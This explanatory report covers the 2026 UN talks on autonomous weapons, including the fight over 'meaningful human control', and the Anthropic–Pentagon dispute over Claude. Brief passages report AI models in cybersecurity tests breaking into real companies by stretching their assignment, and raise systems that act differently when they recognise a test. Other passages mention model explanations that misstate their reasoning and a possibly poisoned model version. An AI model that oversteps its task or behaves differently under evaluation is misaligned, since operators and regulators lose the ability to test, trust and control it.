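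### Judgement and control

The December draft would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully, or whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. For all other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to make sure that their use complies with international law. States should provide it in several ways:

- A responsible chain of command runs the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
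- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system can't significantly change its own mission without a person, including through machine learning during the operation.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it disables itself.
- The weapon stays inside a set perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Like the limit of two automatic shots per Patriot battery considered earlier, a cap on engagements would bound the damage from a shared flaw, whatever its cause.

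In this draft, human control is a means of obeying the law. Many campaigners think that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it would obey the law perfectly. The ICRC therefore asked in August for any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. It is harder for software to judge whether a lorry is a military target, because it may be used by an army one day and carry vegetables the next.

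The UN group instead weakened its text. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported that American and Russian diplomats cut the text on the final day, in a session closed to cameras and civil society. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The diplomats removed a reference to ethical considerations and a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI. They also removed the demand that systems work in a "predictable and reliable" manner, in the last 15 hours of the talks according to Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*.

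A military planner would have little reason to object to those two adjectives. The Pentagon wants its own autonomous weapons shown to be reliable under realistic conditions, and 谭 points out that the 2023 directive, which the Trump administration is now revising, contains provisions similar to several that the diplomats deleted. So the American delegation probably objected more to being obliged to other governments to meet these requirements than to the requirements themselves.

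### What "meaningful" added

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after a treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In 2013 the group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The phrase let diplomats discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what a robot is, and several delegations used it at the first CCW meeting in 2014. The Red Cross first asked for human control without insisting on one adjective, and in November 2026 it called for "meaningful human control", as Jurist reports.

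Article 36 tried to define "meaningful human control". In 2016 its director, Richard Moyes, listed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the weapon and the setting; a person's timely action and ability to intervene; and accountability. Governments mostly endorsed the phrase without adopting the list. Ten years later, the American and Russian lawyers struck out "predictable and reliable", two of the three qualities in the list's first item.

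The United States objected early on to the phrase "meaningful human control" because it considered "meaningful" too subjective. It preferred the wording of its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its 2018 working paper also argued that control is the wrong thing to measure. An operator may control every function of a weapon yet use little judgment, pressing the button by reflex whenever the machine proposes a target. A self-guiding missile may carry out a commander's intention better than a hand-aimed shell. The conduct of Patriot crews in 2003 supports the point about reflexes. But "appropriate" is just as subjective, and it leaves each army to decide what it means.

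Other official formulas fall in between. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British policy of "appropriate human oversight" and a related British document that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The draft's phrase combines these terms. It takes "control" from the campaigners and "judgement" and "appropriate" from the Pentagon, but leaves out "meaningful". The omission drew attention. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event held beside the September session whose title ended with the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

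Supporters of the vague phrase "meaningful human control" can point to the growing number of states willing to negotiate. A government with no drone industry could back human control without taking a position on sensors or machine learning. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. Campaigners also kept using the phrase. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's measures to help users understand their weapons as a key part of "meaningful human control", so for the coalition the phrase had come to cover a list of fairly precise duties.

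Critics can point out that states that disagree about a treaty support human control. In September Russia told a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control was important for obeying the law of war, and that each state should decide its forms and methods. Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control. Both states speak of human control, but Austria's statement implies a treaty while Russia's rules one out.

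The phrase's vagueness seems to have hidden less than the critics suggest. The United States objected publicly for most of the decade. Russia's support for "control" meant less than it sounded, but Russia also said openly that it saw no need for new restrictions. The phrase mainly obscured disagreements among its supporters, such as whether a crew that switches on an automatic defence system is exercising control. Reaching Critical Will describes delegates still arguing in 2025 about what the draft's wording meant. In thirteen years, the phrase did not persuade the governments that build most of the weapons.

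### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

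On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The difference of 65 states gives a rough idea of how much more support the vaguer wording can attract.

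Russia began by blocking the agenda because it objected to letting observers such as the European Union speak, and the talks continued informally to get round its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. By Thursday evening, delegates had put alternatives beside all the main terms of the proposal, and over the next day and a half they weakened it further. The wording of the later stages comes from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final text is not in dispute.

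| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate | A protocol, in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly specifying and codifying existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
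| Saturday, final text | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its chief delegate was said to have no instructions allowing any negotiations. The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

According to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". The treaty's supporters softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant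 achievement" and also a glass half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

### A definition or a commitment

A year earlier, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had named the definition and the means of ensuring human control as the main disagreements, and thought the experts would probably fail to reach consensus. They did reach consensus, including on the definition. Delegates spent the November nights arguing about a verb, which suggests that the definition was not the real obstacle.

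Even so, agreeing on the definition committed governments to little. The December draft left it open to "potential modification", and the experts' mandate left open what kind of instrument the talks would produce. On the last day in September, Turkey put on record its reading that the text created no new obligations and that "must" only restated duties a state already had. In its reading, "control" and "human judgment" also set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon. A government can accept a broad definition on those terms. Once a ban or a duty is attached, every country with air defence batteries will have a reason to want the definition narrower, so the next round will probably reopen it.

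Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Most governments reply that states wrote that law without machines choosing targets in mind. If Russia and Turkey are right that the draft adds nothing to existing duties, a treaty repeating those duties would barely constrain them. Their refusal suggests that they expect courts and rivals to read a binding text more strictly than they do. They may also doubt that their enemies would comply, which is a reasonable worry because inspectors cannot count software.

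Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that "ban or bust" talk obscures how far states agree. The September report partly supports this, since governments that will not sign a treaty together were able to agree on the point at which a drone begins choosing its own targets. That shared definition was useful, but it did not change the dispute over commitments.

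### What "responsible" came to mean

A second set of meetings avoided the treaty question and produced only non-binding texts. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Further summits followed in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States launched its own non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit.

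| Text | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 governments, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts had not invited |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 governments by late 2024, many of them American allies | China, Russia, India |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 governments, including the United States | China, which attended, and Russia |
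| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | 35 of the 85 governments present | The United States and China |

The Hague summit did not agree on what "responsible" meant, and the American declaration supplied most of the meaning. It said states should review weapons for legality, keep senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, train the users, define each use clearly and test the system rigorously for it. The A Coruña text similarly called for human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. By this standard, an autonomous weapon that kills efficiently, lawfully and as tested is responsible. Planners and system safety engineers would recognise the list, since much of it restates their own procedures. Nothing in it would stop a machine from selecting a human target, which some people think should never be allowed.

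The first version of the Political Declaration also called for human control over critical decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November 2023 revision dropped that provision. A year later, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed much the same principle.

The steeper decline came with a change of government in Washington. The United States wrote the declaration in 2023. In 2026, although the words had not changed meaning, it stayed out of the A Coruña text and helped to cut "predictable and reliable" from the UN draft. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise of "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and wants middle powers to carry on without the major powers. Middle powers can write good rules for their own forces, but agreed restraint lasts when rivals fear that others will copy a violation, which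 only works if the rivals have joined the agreement.

The General Assembly has a wider membership and weaker powers. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, initiated by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to 2. A year later, Resolution 80/58 proposed a consultation, which took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation.

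That meeting covered military AI that the CCW leaves out. The CCW definition excludes Lavender, the Israeli target-ranking system, because it does not itself engage anyone, although its lists may influence who dies more than a drone does. In a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, 80/57, the UN General Assembly also mentions dangers that concern arms control specialists, including a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

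### Loss of control in the UN texts

The CCW draft comes closest to AI safety researchers' concerns where it forbids a weapon from significantly changing its own mission and asks for a way to deactivate the weapon. The Political Declaration similarly asks that states be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. It adds that a system that keeps learning must not lose its critical safety features.

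All of these provisions assume that the weapon will stay within its limits, or that its operators will notice when it does not. The cybersecurity tests of 2026 show why a safety researcher would want more. The models that broke into real companies kept their original assignment but interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. A drone that stretched its idea of a "military object" in the same way would be breaking the law of war, but nobody could point to a changed parameter, and its operators would have no particular reason to switch it off. None of the texts covers a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test, which matters for any rule that relies on testing.

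The AI safety summits left the opposite gap, covering loss of control but mostly not military use. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged risks from losing control of systems that do not share human intentions, but their declaration does not mention armed forces. South Korea then hosted two AI summits in Seoul within four months in 2024, one on safety in May and one on military use in September. At the first, 16 companies made safety commitments about their most capable models. The second dealt with governments' military use of AI, so a frontier model in a targeting system could be covered by neither. At the Paris summit of February 2025, about two dozen countries signed a side declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, the closest the two series have come to overlapping. The EU's AI Act also exempts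 systems used only for military purposes.

### What scientists contributed

Scientists were prominent in the early CCW talks. The roboticists Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey debated at the first meeting in 2014. Arkin thought machines might one day obey the law of war better than frightened soldiers, while Sharkey thought machines could not tell civilians from fighters. The AI researcher Stuart Russell addressed the 2015 meeting. That year, thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

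Their part in the drafting is harder to trace. The December draft refers to automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), bias in data sets and realistic simulation, all terms from psychology and engineering. In September, Robert in den Bosch thanked academia, among others, for its expertise. But the five working papers that UNODA lists for 2026 came from Egypt, Turkey, the Red Cross, in den Bosch and a group called the Human Flag Association. During the last session, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran four workshops in which delegates applied the law of war to realistic scenarios.

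The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, is one of the few people active in both AI safety and the Geneva talks. He campaigned there for a treaty, and ABC News quotes his complaint that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year". Engineers could have helped most with the words "predictable" and "reliable", since they know how to turn such words into test requirements, but the lawyers removed both words after observers had left the room.

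## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Six months before American diplomats helped to remove the word "reliable" from the UN draft, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over whether AI was reliable enough to run a weapon. Anthropic's model Claude was already in use on classified networks. The dispute went to court, where both sides filed emails and sworn statements, so outsiders can check what each side meant by the disputed words.

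### Two exceptions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, most of which is undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

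Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it denies to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon's staff asked Claude, and once the Pentagon had the model, Anthropic had no technical means to block a forbidden use or shut the model down.

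In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

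Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed that ban. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it applied only to customers who used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

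On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote the memo that justified the label, calling Anthropic "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

### One label, two legal definitions

The supply chain label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth relied on two laws that both use the term, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the first designation in March and struck it down in August. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation, and it upheld it in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over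 Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a small AI news site, quotes the September opinion at length.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, first passed in 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
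| Does motive matter? | Yes, because Congress had covert attacks in mind | No |
| Why Hegseth acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, 2 to 1 |

The outcome depended largely on the definitions in the two laws. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Under the broader law they were applying, Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to behave in certain ways, and its good intentions are irrelevant.

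On that reading, every AI developer manipulates its product, because AI models are made by training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" should take its meaning from neighbouring words such as "sabotage". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

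The two courts also disagreed about motive, and the evidence better supports Lin's view. Michael's memo says that the risk grew because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also changed its explanation. Michael first swore that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After the company explained that it couldn't, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. The appeals court's explanation can still be true of the contract, since the Pentagon would probably have dropped any supplier that refused the clause, but it doesn't account for the public denunciation or the attempt to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon's other suppliers.

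The second label remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, but her order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

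### What the disputed words meant

Both sides used "lawful" to mean anything the law does not forbid, but they disagreed about whether that was a sufficient limit. Amodei gave the example that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needs a day to turn one person's records into a profile. Profiling a million people would take 4,000 analysts a full working year, so a shortage of analysts protects most people where the law does not. A capable model would remove that protection by doing the analysts' work, without anyone breaking the law.

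The term "mass surveillance" caused real confusion. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said the department had no interest in it and that it was illegal. Amodei thought some of it was legal. Parnell may have meant unauthorised spying, while Amodei included the analysis of purchased records. A shared definition could clear this up, and the Pentagon soon agreed on one with another company.

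OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic, and later published the main clauses. The deal lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Within days, the two sides added a ban on intentionally using them for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon thus agreed to much of what it had refused Anthropic.

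But the word "intentionally" leaves out one of Anthropic's concerns. The company had told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If an agent asked to trace one suspect's contacts also compiled files on several thousand other people, it would not obviously break OpenAI's clause.

"Autonomous" also had more than one meaning. Parnell said the Pentagon did not want weapons "that operate without human involvement". Amodei's exclusion covered weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate the choice of targets. The two could have agreed with each other's statements and still disagreed about a drone that finds its own targets after a commander launches it. Parnell could say a human was involved because someone launched the drone, while Amodei could call it fully autonomous because nobody chose the target.

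OpenAI's weapons clause avoids this problem by letting the Pentagon decide. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy, so the clause mostly holds it to its own rules. OpenAI said it also kept technical safeguards, including its own filters and staff with security clearances. Amodei told his employees that these safeguards were "safety theater".

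Google agreed to similar terms, The Information reported in April. Google allowed its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract described the models as not intended for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. These agreements suggest that the Pentagon could accept the wording Anthropic wanted as long as the Pentagon decided what that wording required.

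When Amodei called models unreliable, he meant that they would make mistakes, such as attacking the wrong target. The Pentagon worried about whether it could depend on the supplier. Michael wrote of "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Realistic trials would address Amodei's worry, and he says the department did not accept his offer to work with it on reliability. Addressing Michael's worry would require evidence about what a supplier can do after delivery.

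The facts favoured Anthropic on that point. It can't access a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The appeals judges answered that the Pentagon must eventually accept new versions, because it can't use models "trapped in amber". That is a fair point, and testing might miss a flaw that someone had deliberately hidden. AI safety researchers have much the same worry, but they suspect the model itself, while the Pentagon suspected the company that made it. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can read, so the objection applied equally to OpenAI and Google.

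The two sides also had different people in mind when they discussed human oversight. Anthropic wanted trained troops to exercise judgement over weapons, while Michael feared that Anthropic's own staff would do the overseeing. He swore that in December 2025 the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. The disputed exchange about missile attacks took place the same month.

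Anthropic may have thought its offer of exceptions was generous, but a commander would take it to mean making a phone call after a warning before being able to fire. The remedy was to list the exceptions in advance. This looks like a misunderstanding that better drafting could have fixed.

Another misunderstanding concerned Venezuela. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. Before the Pentagon applied the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop anything. Amodei's assurance did not end the dispute, just as McNamara's explanation of missile defence had not persuaded Kosygin.

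### Who decides when the law is silent

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, not company managers, should answer for the use of force, and it would hold even if all these misunderstandings were cleared up. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use takes a share in command that nobody gave it, which to a commander is a loss of control even if the model works perfectly. After the April ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

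The practical difficulty grows with the number of suppliers. A headquarters using ten models, each with two prohibitions set by its supplier, would have to check a plan against 20 rules that no legislature wrote, and some would probably conflict. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that Lin gave this kind of uncertainty too little weight when the supplier is critical to the mission.

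Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are less contradictory than they look, because depending on one supplier for something essential is itself a danger, as it is for a country that buys all its gas from one neighbour.

This argument justifies buying from someone else, which Amodei and Lin both accepted was the Pentagon's right, but not the rest of what Hegseth did. Section 3252 required him to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no sign that he had. For example, a contract clause in February could have barred suppliers from disabling or modifying military AI without approval, as President Trump's order did in June. That would have dealt with the fear of sabotage and left the argument about surveillance and weapons to the negotiators.

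Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. An engine maker can refuse to certify an engine above a certain temperature without claiming a veto over the air force. Anthropic's exclusions had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work. The break-ins during Claude's cybersecurity tests supported Amodei's doubts about dependability, but they also weakened Anthropic's claim to know where its product fails, because its checks had missed the risk.

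The engine comparison fits the exclusion of autonomous weapons but not the exclusion of surveillance. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, so in principle better test results could end that disagreement. A perfectly accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, and Anthropic would object to it even more. That objection was a political judgement rather than an engineering one, because it set the company's view of what a democracy should permit against what lawmakers had so far permitted. Anthropic may well have been right about the gap in the law.

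The two sides therefore disagreed about authority more over surveillance, where the Pentagon later accepted more of the wording, than over weapons, where they mostly needed evidence and a decision about who would judge it. It is unclear how close they came to a settlement. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that both issues were negotiable in private, but by then the president had said publicly that no company would dictate how the military fights, and a compromise would have been embarrassing.

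### Officers, rivals and Congress

Anthropic drew support from former military leaders as well as from the AI industry. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for it in March, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, joined another in April. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, in a personal capacity, although their employers had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists only one outside brief for the government, Thayer's. This imbalance is weak evidence of who was right in law, since Anthropic lost the case, but many contractors evidently feared the same treatment.

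Some critics distrusted both sides. Joseph Getto, writing on the blog of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wants the law to set the limits, not the Pentagon or Silicon Valley. His *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (2026) describes Anthropic as defending a requirement for a "human in the loop". This overstates the position of the company, which accepts partly autonomous weapons now and might accept fully autonomous ones later. It could lead readers to think that Anthropic shared the arms control movement's principle, when the company objected mainly to the current state of the technology.

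Getto would require a human decision for any lethal or escalatory act, readable explanations of AI recommendations, records that investigators can audit, access for cleared inspectors to a model's internal workings, and a ban on AI in nuclear command. The audit records look achievable. The explanations are harder, because a model can give a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

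Getto also urges support for the AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in March. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions closely follow Anthropic's. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but that approval does not make them law.

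Legislation would suit each side's stated position better than the contract fight did. The Pentagon said it would obey the law, and Amodei said the law had fallen behind. If Congress banned the two uses, "any lawful use" would exclude them, and Anthropic could sign the Pentagon's clause without giving up either exception. Lawyers would still have to define "mass" surveillance and human authorisation, but courts and congressional committees could then review their definitions.
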